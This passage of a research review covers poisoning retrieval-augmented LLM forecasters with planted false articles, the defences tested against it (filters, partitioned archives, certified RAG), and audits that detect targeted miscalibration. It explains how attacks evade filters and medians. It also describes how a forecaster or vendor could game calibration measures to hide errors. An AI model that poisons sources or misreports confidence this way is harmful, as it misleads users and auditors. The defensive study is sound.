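| 5 | 22 points | 13 points | 74% | 52% |

With one false article, the reversal rate was close to the 12% to 13% seen without an attack. With five, the system combined only about seven forecasts, so those based on false articles were the majority and determined the median.

This defence improved the forecaster on clean runs, lowering its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. The small model tended to raise its forecast when it read many articles together, whatever their content, and reading them separately avoided this. A stronger forecaster might gain less, or might lose accuracy because no single forecast draws on several articles.

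### Publisher lists and tests for machine-written text

Lu and Zhang also tried accepting articles only from the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in the archive. This blocked five false articles from obscure publishers almost completely, with a reversal rate of 14%, and left the clean Brier score almost unchanged at 0.248. But the system did not verify publishers' names, and in a further test the list gave no protection, with a reversal rate of 77%. Lu and Zhang conclude that a publisher list needs proof of origin, such as verified domains or digitally signed news feeds. Even with such proof, a list would let in false stories from any publisher on it.

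Another filter flagged text that a language model could predict unusually well, which can indicate machine writing. At a threshold that rejected 5% of genuine news, it removed every false article in the original attack. When Lu and Zhang changed how they produced the articles, it caught only 31%, and the rest still reversed 67% of opposing forecasts. Because such a filter detects a style of writing, it can miss false articles written in another style and may reject true ones written by a machine.

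Filters that look for injected instructions can also fail badly. *Confidently Wrong* tested three filters, and their miss rates ranged from 1% to 97% depending on the filter and the kind of attack. The filters gave the attacks they missed an average probability of 1% or less of being attacks, so a slightly stricter threshold would catch few of them.

### Asking the model to remove false passages

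Zhang and Stadie had the forecasting model judge each retrieved passage separately and remove any it considered fabricated. This cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23% on 100 stock questions, and from 67% to 17% on ForecastBench stock questions. Both results are close to the 20% reversal rate they found when the system never read the false article.

The filter removed 99.7% of the false articles but also 34% of the genuine passages. In a control test that gave the model recent news it had not retrieved, the filter removed 47% of the genuine articles. In 5% of cases it removed everything, and the model forecast from the question alone.

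The filter was worse at catching a different kind of false article, removing only 35% of them. These articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter, while wholly invented stories reversed 74% without it. The filter therefore still reduced the most an attacker could achieve from 74% to about 32%.

### Partitioned archives

Zhang and Stadie's other defence divided the news archive into eight parts. The system made one forecast from a search of each part and reported the median. A single false article is in only one part, so it can directly affect only one forecast.

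This reduced the reversal rate from 82% to 14%. That comparison favours the defence, because the undefended system was given the false article for all eight forecasts. When the systems searched for themselves on ForecastBench questions, the defence reduced the rate less, from 22% to 14%, partly because the undefended system seldom found the article.

Four false articles raised the partitioned system's reversal rate from 15% to 38%. An undefended system that also took the median of eight forecasts had a rate of 33% on the same questions. With only about 30 questions, the small difference between the two systems means little, but the partition no longer offered much protection.

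Combining the two defences worked better. The system searched each part separately, filtered the passages from each, and took the median of the eight forecasts. The table shows reversal rates for invented articles and for the kind that often passed the filter. When Zhang and Stadie reran the undefended system without any attack, 9% of comparable forecasts reversed.

| Planted articles | Partition only | Partition and filter |
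|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| 4 invented | 38.5% | 10.6% |
| 1 that often passes the filter | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 that often pass | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| 8 that often pass | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| 16 that often pass | 25.9% | 17.9% |

The combined defence held against four articles of either kind but was weaker against sixteen. The increase from four to sixteen articles was 11 points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 20 on 42 questions. Zhang and Stadie did not test more than sixteen.

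With sixteen articles, 38% of the individual forecasts used at least one planted passage that had survived the filter. If these forecasts had been spread independently over the questions, a majority of the eight forecasts would have been affected on about 14% of questions. A majority were actually affected on 38% of questions, so the planted text was concentrated on certain ones, where the median offered little protection. That concentration would help an attacker who needs to succeed on only a few questions.

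### The cost on days without an attack

These defences also change forecasts when there is no attack. Zhang and Stadie compared the decisions made without an attack (up, down or no call) with and without each defence. Some decisions change on any rerun, so the table also includes the rate of change from rerunning alone.

| Defence | Clean decisions changed | Changed by a rerun without the defence |
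|---|---|---|
| Filter | 27% | 18% |
| Partition | 21% | 9% |
| Both | 29% | 9% |

The combined defence discarded 39% of the genuine passages it retrieved. It also raised the share of "no call" results from 62% to 76%, so users got fewer forecasts they could act on. Each forecast required 48 language model queries, 40 of them for filtering, compared with one in a simple system.

The partition alone reduced the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third. The median had the same weakness in the example with five reports, where it ignored the only report with real news. Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy when either defence was used alone, but their test could not detect a difference of a few points.

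Partitioning also requires control of the archive, so a company can partition its own document collection but not the web. Of the defences Zhang and Stadie tested, a forecaster that searches the open web can use only the filter.

None of these tests measured calibration under attack. Zhang and Stadie tested the defences on stock returns, which are not probabilities. Lu and Zhang's forecasters gave probabilities, but the published Brier scores for the defended versions come only from runs without an attack. The results show that the defences can keep an attack from reversing a forecast, but not whether the model's confidence would match its accuracy on targeted and untargeted questions.

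### What certified methods guarantee

Some RAG defences come with a certificate, which is a proof that some property of the output holds whatever the planted text contains, as long as the number of planted passages stays within a limit. The best known is RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). It splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers.

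Voting on a multiple-choice question shows how a certificate works. Suppose the system counts one vote from each of ten passages, one of them planted, and the votes from the nine genuine passages split six to three in favor of one answer. The planted passage can narrow the vote only to six to four, so the answer cannot change.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore either counts keywords across the separate answers or adds up the next-token probabilities that the model computes from each group. One group can add at most 1 to a keyword's count or a token's total, which limits the attacker's influence.

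On one question set, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack. For 38% of questions, the answer would provably stay correct whatever the attacker planted. Most of the tests allowed one planted passage in ten. Like the median, RobustRAG also needs useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones.

The certificate covers the quality of the answer, not the model's confidence in it. The system uses token probabilities to help choose its words, but Xiang and colleagues give no guarantee for any probability it might report to the user.

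Averaging would provide a limited guarantee of that kind. If a system reported the average of ten probabilities, one for each passage, replacing one passage could change the result by at most 10 points. That could still push a wrong answer past a 95% threshold for automatic approval. If the average confidence in the answer is 90% and one passage gives it only 40%, replacing that passage with one that gives 100% raises the average to 96%. Averaging also wouldn't correct confidence that was already too high before the replacement.

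A newer method, presented in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), converts combinations of passages into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and chooses a combination close to more than half of the others. The paper proves a limit on how far planted passages can move the resulting vector, but not on how much they can change the answer or its confidence. The proof also requires that more than half of the combinations contain no planted passage. With pairs drawn from ten passages, this holds for two planted passages (28 of 45 pairs are clean) but not for three (21 of 45).

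*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to protecting confidence because it is designed to keep planted documents out of the model's context. The model answers from each document separately, and another model detects which answers contradict each other. The system then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie. If the contradiction detector never made a mistake and planted documents were a minority, the system would keep exactly the genuine ones.

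The researchers prove that, with an imperfect detector, the chance of keeping only genuine documents approaches 100% as the number of documents grows, provided no more than a fifth are planted. With eight genuine documents, the proof applies only if the detector wrongly reports a contradiction between two genuine answers less than about 6% of the time. With 80 genuine documents, the limit is about 0.6%. The detector they used was 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one, but those figures count all kinds of error, not just false contradictions.

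If the selection succeeds, planted text cannot affect the model's confidence directly, but the selection itself might. Genuine documents sometimes disagree, and a model that sees only those that agree could become too confident even without an attack. Shen and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this overconfidence.

Their method also depends on the planted document contradicting the genuine ones. This is reasonable when the attacker wants to change the model's answer. But if the genuine documents already lead the model to a wrong answer with 60% confidence, an attacker who wants to raise this to 96% can plant a document that agrees with them, and the detector would find no contradiction.

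## Which measurements reveal targeted miscalibration?

Researchers can detect targeted miscalibration by measuring confidence and accuracy on the targeted questions alone and comparing them with a run without the adversarial context. An average over all questions can easily hide it, because the targeted questions may be few and overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. An operator who doesn't know the targets has to guess which groups of questions might contain them and check enough answers in each.

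### Dilution and cancellation

Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions, and an attacker has targeted 100 of them. It answers those 100 with 90% confidence and 10% accuracy, and is perfectly calibrated on the rest. The gap between confidence and accuracy on the targeted questions is 0.80, but they make up only 1% of the questions, so the overall expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The attack lowers overall accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and raises the Brier score by 0.0064.

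A modest audit could not detect such a small change. If an auditor checks 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten confidence bins, even a perfectly calibrated system will have a measured ECE of about 0.03, because accuracy in each bin varies by chance.

Cancellation can hide much larger errors. Suppose a system gives 80% confidence to every answer in two equally large groups, and gets 100% right in one group and 60% in the other. Its overall accuracy is also 80%, so its ECE is zero. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals, but perfectly calibrated on average.

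An attack can even improve the ECE. If a system gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence each and gets 820 right, its ECE is 0.02. If an attacker then makes 20 of the right answers wrong without changing their confidence, the ECE falls to zero.

### Attacks that left the average intact

Zhang and Stadie's attack on stock forecasts hardly changed average accuracy, although it reversed most of the forecasts that opposed the attacker. The table shows how often the simple systems predicted the right direction with the false article in their context.

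| Questions | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All stock questions | 48% | 52% |
| Attacker's direction was wrong | 50% | 15% |
| Attacker's direction was right | 46% | 86% |
| All ForecastBench stock questions | 55% | 56% |
| Attacker's direction was wrong | 51% | 27% |
| Attacker's direction was right | 59% | 88% |

The researchers chose the attacker's directions without knowing the outcomes, and 96 of the 183 on the main stock questions (52%) turned out to be right. The attacked forecasts mostly followed those directions, so they were also right 52% of the time, and anyone trading on them would mostly have made the trades the attacker wanted.

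The harm didn't show in the average accuracy partly because the clean forecasts were no more accurate than chance. If they had been right 80% of the time, following an attacker who was right 52% of the time would have clearly lowered accuracy. Accuracy is therefore least useful for detecting this harm on questions that are hard to predict.

Lu and Zhang found that an attack can improve a forecaster's average score. False articles supporting "no" lowered their basic forecaster's average forecast from 49% to about 39%, closer to the 15% of events that happened, and improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217. The articles also reversed 62% of the forecasts that had leaned towards "yes". Lower forecasts were worse for the events that happened, but the gain on the other 85% outweighed this harm.

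### Clean, placebo and planted runs

Researchers can run the same system on each question with and without the planted text, so differences in difficulty between questions don't distort the comparison. They can measure how answers and confidence change without knowing the right answers, which they need only to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy.

The placebo mattered in Lu and Zhang's tests because their small models' average forecast rose with the number of retrieved articles, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. In their Hermes forecaster, five false articles supporting "yes" reversed 76% of "no" forecasts, but five balanced articles, the placebo, also reversed 32%.

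The precision of an accuracy estimate depends more on the number of questions than on the number of forecasts. Zhang and Stadie's accuracy figures for the main stock questions come from 2,745 forecasts on only 183 questions, and forecasts on the same question share the same news and false article. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be about 1 point if all the forecasts were independent, but it is about 3.7 points with 183 independent questions. Zhang and Stadie therefore resampled whole questions to calculate their intervals, which gave a range of −3 to +12 points for the change in average accuracy.

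Paired runs show how a system responds to the attacks the researchers thought of. They don't show whether someone is attacking it now, and a system that passes may still be vulnerable to another kind of claim, as Jev 1.14 was to false interpretations.

### Errors in the attacker's direction

If researchers know which way the attacker wanted each forecast to move, they can give errors in that direction a positive sign. For a forecast p and an outcome y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not),

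signed error = s × (p − y)

where s is +1 if the attacker wants a higher forecast and −1 if the attacker wants a lower one.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of 100 events, and half of them happen. An attacker pushes 50 of the forecasts up to 85% and the other 50 down to 15%, and half the events in each set happen. The average forecast is still 50%, which matches how often the events happen. But the average error, counted as positive in the attacker's direction, rises from 0 to 0.35 because the forecasts in both sets are 35 points too far in that direction.

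Splitting results by whether the attacker was right can also show whether a defence works. On the ForecastBench questions where the attacker was wrong, the false article reduced accuracy by 25 points. When Zhang and Stadie had the model remove passages it considered fabricated, this loss became a gain of 4 points, with an interval from −4 to 11.

In a test, the researchers choose the direction, but the operator of a live system has to infer it, for example from what a suspicious document supports or who would profit. If the operator guesses wrong on half the questions, the errors cancel again.

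### Confident errors

If a system accepts answers above a confidence threshold and acts on them, the harmful mistakes are the wrong answers it accepts. An operator can estimate how common these are by checking only the accepted answers.

This rate needs a clean baseline, because models make many confident errors without an attacker. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the chance that an AI agent would complete each of 100 programming tasks. The estimate was at least 70% in 62% of the cases where the agent failed, but below 30% in only 11% of the cases where it succeeded.

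The 62% is the share of failures that received high confidence. An operator also needs the share of high-confidence answers that are wrong. If an attack doubled the number of failures without changing how confidence was distributed among them, the first share would stay at 62% but the second would rise.

Counting confident errors misses attacks that lower confidence in right answers. It also detects attacks poorly when there are few targets. In the earlier purchasing example, the attack raised the number of wrong answers above the threshold from 18 in 600 to 23 in 605, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

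### Uniform and selective shifts

An operator can easily correct a uniform shift in confidence, such as a 10-point rise on every answer, but can't easily correct a shift that affects only the targeted questions.

Kaddour and colleagues show how to tell these cases apart. They asked the models to look for bugs in finished work before estimating its chance of success, which made the models less confident. They then compared the drop in confidence on failed work with the drop on successful work.

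| Model | Drop on successes | Drop on failures | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55, 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug search lowered confidence by nearly the same amount on good and bad work. It reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but a standard correction of the original estimates reduced it to 0.01 while leaving the model just as poor at telling success from failure. For Gemini and Claude, the search seemed to lower confidence more on bad work, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

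An audit can make the same comparison by subtracting the change in confidence on untargeted questions from the change on targeted ones. If confidence in the answers given rises by 12 points on the targeted questions and 10 on the others, most of the change is uniform, whereas if it rises by 30 and 0 points, the change is selective. AUROC over all questions is a poor substitute because changing the confidence in 1% of the answers hardly affects the overall ranking.

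### Removing one document at a time

An operator can find out which text is responsible for an answer by removing each retrieved document in turn and running the question again. If confidence falls from 95% to 40% when one web page is missing, the answer depends on that page, and a person can check the page. This method works without knowing the right answers, but it requires an extra run for every document.

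The method works best against a single planted document. Ten false articles raised the forecasts of Lu and Zhang's basic forecaster by 27 points on average, only about 5 points more than five articles did, or about 1 point per extra article. Removing one of ten would therefore hardly change the forecast, and the operator couldn't distinguish that change from the average difference of 6 points between two clean runs. The operator would have to remove all the documents that make the same claim.

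Strong dependence on one document also doesn't prove that the document is false. An answer about a bankruptcy would depend just as strongly on a genuine report if it were the only one.

### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. For example, if law questions are one group, the model must be right on 80% of the law questions it answers with 80% confidence. Its accuracy must also match its confidence at every other confidence level and in every other group. The groups may overlap, so one question can belong to both "law" and "recent events".

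Detommaso and colleagues applied this to four open language models. They grouped questions by clustering similar ones, or by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it involved mathematics. The basic procedure uses labelled answers to find the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error. If answers about law with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, it lowers their confidence to 60%. It then looks for the next large error. One correction can disturb another because the groups overlap, but each lowers the Brier score on the labelled answers, so the procedure eventually stops.

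The table shows typical calibration errors (root mean square) on four topics from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Topic | No correction | One correction for all questions | Corrections by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 42 points | 15 points | 14 points |
| Law | 36 points | 10 points | 9 points |
| Mathematics | 40 points | 16 points | 15 points |
| Security | 39 points | 19 points | 15 points |

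Most of the improvement came from applying the same correction to all questions, and dividing them into groups usually added little. The test didn't include an attack, which could make calibration far worse in one group than in the others.

Small groups are a problem for multicalibration because its approximate version allows them larger errors. Each group's average squared error can be as high as α divided by the group's share of all questions, where α is a tolerance the developer chooses. If α is 0.001, the typical error may be about 4.5 percentage points for a group with half the questions, but about 32 for a group with 1% of them.

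The basic procedure also tends to fit chance variation in small groups. Detommaso and colleagues offer an improved version that stops correcting when the next set of answers is too small. This prevents bad corrections but could also leave a small targeted group uncorrected. They also state that their guarantees cover only prompts like those in the labelled data, not adversarially generated ones.

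Whether multicalibration can reveal an attack depends on which groups the operator chooses. In the 10,000-question example, a group's gap is 0.80 times the share of its questions that the attacker has targeted. If the targets are spread evenly over topics, each topic has a gap of 0.008, the same as the average. But if the operator defines a group of 200 answers that each rest on a single source less than a month old, and all 100 targets are in it, that group's gap is 0.40.

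Useful groups for measuring calibration are based on how an attacker could reach the system as well as what the questions are about. For example, one group could be answers based on pages that anyone can edit. An attacker who knows the groups can try to avoid them, for instance by planting a second source.

### How many answers to check

If a group's answers have 90% confidence and the system is calibrated, the measured accuracy of 100 checked answers has a standard error of

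√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03

or 3 points. An auditor could then reliably notice an error of 10 points, but not one of 3. If the group makes up 1% of all questions, the auditor would have to check about 10,000 randomly chosen answers to get 100 from the group.

Far fewer answers are enough to detect an extreme attack. A system that is calibrated at 90% confidence has only a 0.16% chance of getting five or fewer of ten answers right. If its true accuracy is 10%, it will almost certainly get five or fewer right. Ten answers from the targeted group would expose the attack in the 10,000-question example, but a random sample would need about 1,000 answers to include that many from the group.

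Sampling directly from the group avoids most of this work, but the operator has to define the group first. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 50 calibrated groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an auditor should expect two or three alarms by chance. The auditor should therefore check new answers from the flagged groups before concluding that an attack occurred.

### The cost to people who act on forecasts

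A calibration error matters to a user only if it changes what the user does. Hu and Wu measure this with calibration decision loss. It is the most that anyone's average payoff could improve, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, if each stated probability were replaced with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that probability.

They prove that the loss is between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. It is therefore at most 0.016 in the 10,000-question example, so dilution affects this measure too.

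A small average calibration error can still be expensive for a particular user. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers with one invoice each. It can insure each invoice for $1, and it loses $200 on an uninsured invoice if the customer defaults. Twenty customers will default. Ten of them plant reassuring text, and the model gives them a 0% chance of defaulting. It correctly gives the other ten a 100% chance, and the 980 customers who will pay a 0% chance.

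| Forecasts | Brier score | Invoices insured | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked model | 0.010 | 10 | $2,010 |
| 2% for every customer | 0.020 | 1,000 | $1,000 |

The attacked model has half the Brier score but costs the company twice as much. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that optimising forecasts for a single scoring rule, such as the Brier score, cannot protect every possible decision-maker.

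For this company, replacing the 0% forecasts with the true rate of about 1% would save $1,010, or about $1 per invoice. The saving per invoice is only 0.005 on a scale where the largest possible loss, $200, counts as 1. An operator that knows what its mistakes cost should therefore calculate the loss in money.

Some calibration measures barely change when forecasts change slightly, so they can miss an attack that moves forecasts just across a threshold. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster that gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points to 50% would make it perfectly calibrated, so a measure based on that distance is close to zero. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 50% is wrong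 every day. The ECE is 0.50, so it reveals the problem.

### Measures that a forecaster can game

Developers may use calibration measures to train and choose models, so it matters whether a forecaster can improve its result by misreporting. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that this is possible under all earlier calibration measures. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster that reports them exactly never gives the same forecast twice. Without binning, ECE then compares each forecast with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the measured error is at least 0.33. A forecaster that always answers 50% has a measured error of about 0.004 after 10,000 events. Grouping similar forecasts into bins reduces this problem but does not remove it.

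A forecaster who sees outcomes along the way can also use later forecasts to cancel an earlier calibration error. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which some events are coin tosses and the forecaster knows the outcomes of later events in advance. Suppose it gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses, and 55 come up heads. It can then give 50% to ten later events that it knows will not happen. Now 55 of the 110 events it gave 50% have happened, so it has no calibration error at 50%.

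A vendor could hide an attack in the same way. If a model gives 95% confidence to five wrong answers, the vendor could have it give the same confidence to 95 answers that are certain to be right. Together, the 100 answers would appear perfectly calibrated, because 95% of them are right.

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster minimises the measure's expected value by reporting the true probabilities. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) introduced this requirement and a measure that satisfies it approximately. Hartline and colleagues then found an exactly truthful measure for forecasters who make all their forecasts before seeing any outcomes. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a random cutoff, sums the differences between forecast and outcome in each bin, adds the squares of the two sums, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result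 over all cutoffs. The measure's expected value is the error against the true probabilities plus a term for chance that the forecaster cannot change, so reporting the true probabilities minimises it.

Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure that reliably separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones can be exactly truthful when the forecaster sees outcomes along the way. Suppose ten coin tosses are followed by ten events that are certain to happen. In the rare case that all ten tosses come up tails, an honest forecaster has ten forecasts of 50% for heads and no heads. It would look better calibrated if it kept saying 50% for the certain events, because half of the 20 events would then have happened. But a forecaster can gain very little from such rare cases, and Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of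 forecasts grows.

An auditor also has to be able to estimate a measure from a sample. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, point out that ECE gives guarantees about decisions but often cannot be estimated reliably. The distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster can be estimated reliably but lacks those guarantees. They propose checking calibration over ranges of forecasts, such as all those between 60% and 80%. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) presents another measure, rankECE, that can be estimated reliably and also gives guarantees about decisions.

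Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that Rossellini and colleagues' measure protects users only against errors they could correct without changing the order of the forecasts. Their own measure is a version of decision loss that first rounds the forecasts to a grid. It covers every kind of correction, provided users also round the forecasts before acting on them. Halving its estimation error takes slightly more than four times as many answers, compared with eight times for binned ECE.

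Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that a calibration measure must sometimes reward misreporting if it gives calibrated forecasts a low error and always limits the losses of people who act on the forecasts. This conflict between truthfulness and usefulness for decisions largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise.

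These measures solve incentive and estimation problems, but they do not remove dilution. In the 10,000-question example, the exactly truthful measure rises by only about 0.000064, which is 0.008 squared. An auditor still has to apply any of these measures separately to the targeted group.

### An audit in order

1. Choose the targeted, related and unrelated questions before running anything, along with the groups, the confidence threshold and the measures. This prevents the auditor from picking whichever group happens to look worst.

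2. Make a private copy of the documents and keep the model version fixed. Record stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement among samples where the system provides them, because an attack may affect one and not another.

3. Run every question twice without planted text, once with harmless documents as a placebo, and then with planted text. Vary the kind of false claim, its direction and the number of documents.

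4. Record everything the model reads in each run, including summaries and saved notes.

5. Check the answers against outcomes or trusted records. Agreement between models is not a safe substitute. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict success before a task began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

6. Compare the change in the gap on targeted questions with the change under the placebo, and report the ECE of each untargeted group. Add the signed error, the rate of confident errors and the cost of the resulting decisions. Calculate intervals by resampling questions.

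7. For confident wrong answers, remove the retrieved documents one at a time, and then in groups that make the same claim, to find the text responsible.

8. Repeat the clean, placebo and planted runs with each defence switched on.

9. Once the system is in use, check extra answers from the groups that an attacker could reach most easily. For forecasts, also compare the system with an outside reference such as a market price, as Lu and Zhang recommend. In one of their tests, the market gave a 1% chance that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by a given date, and false articles raised the model's forecast from 15% to 85%. A difference that large is a reason to check the sources before acting, even though the market could be the one that is wrong.
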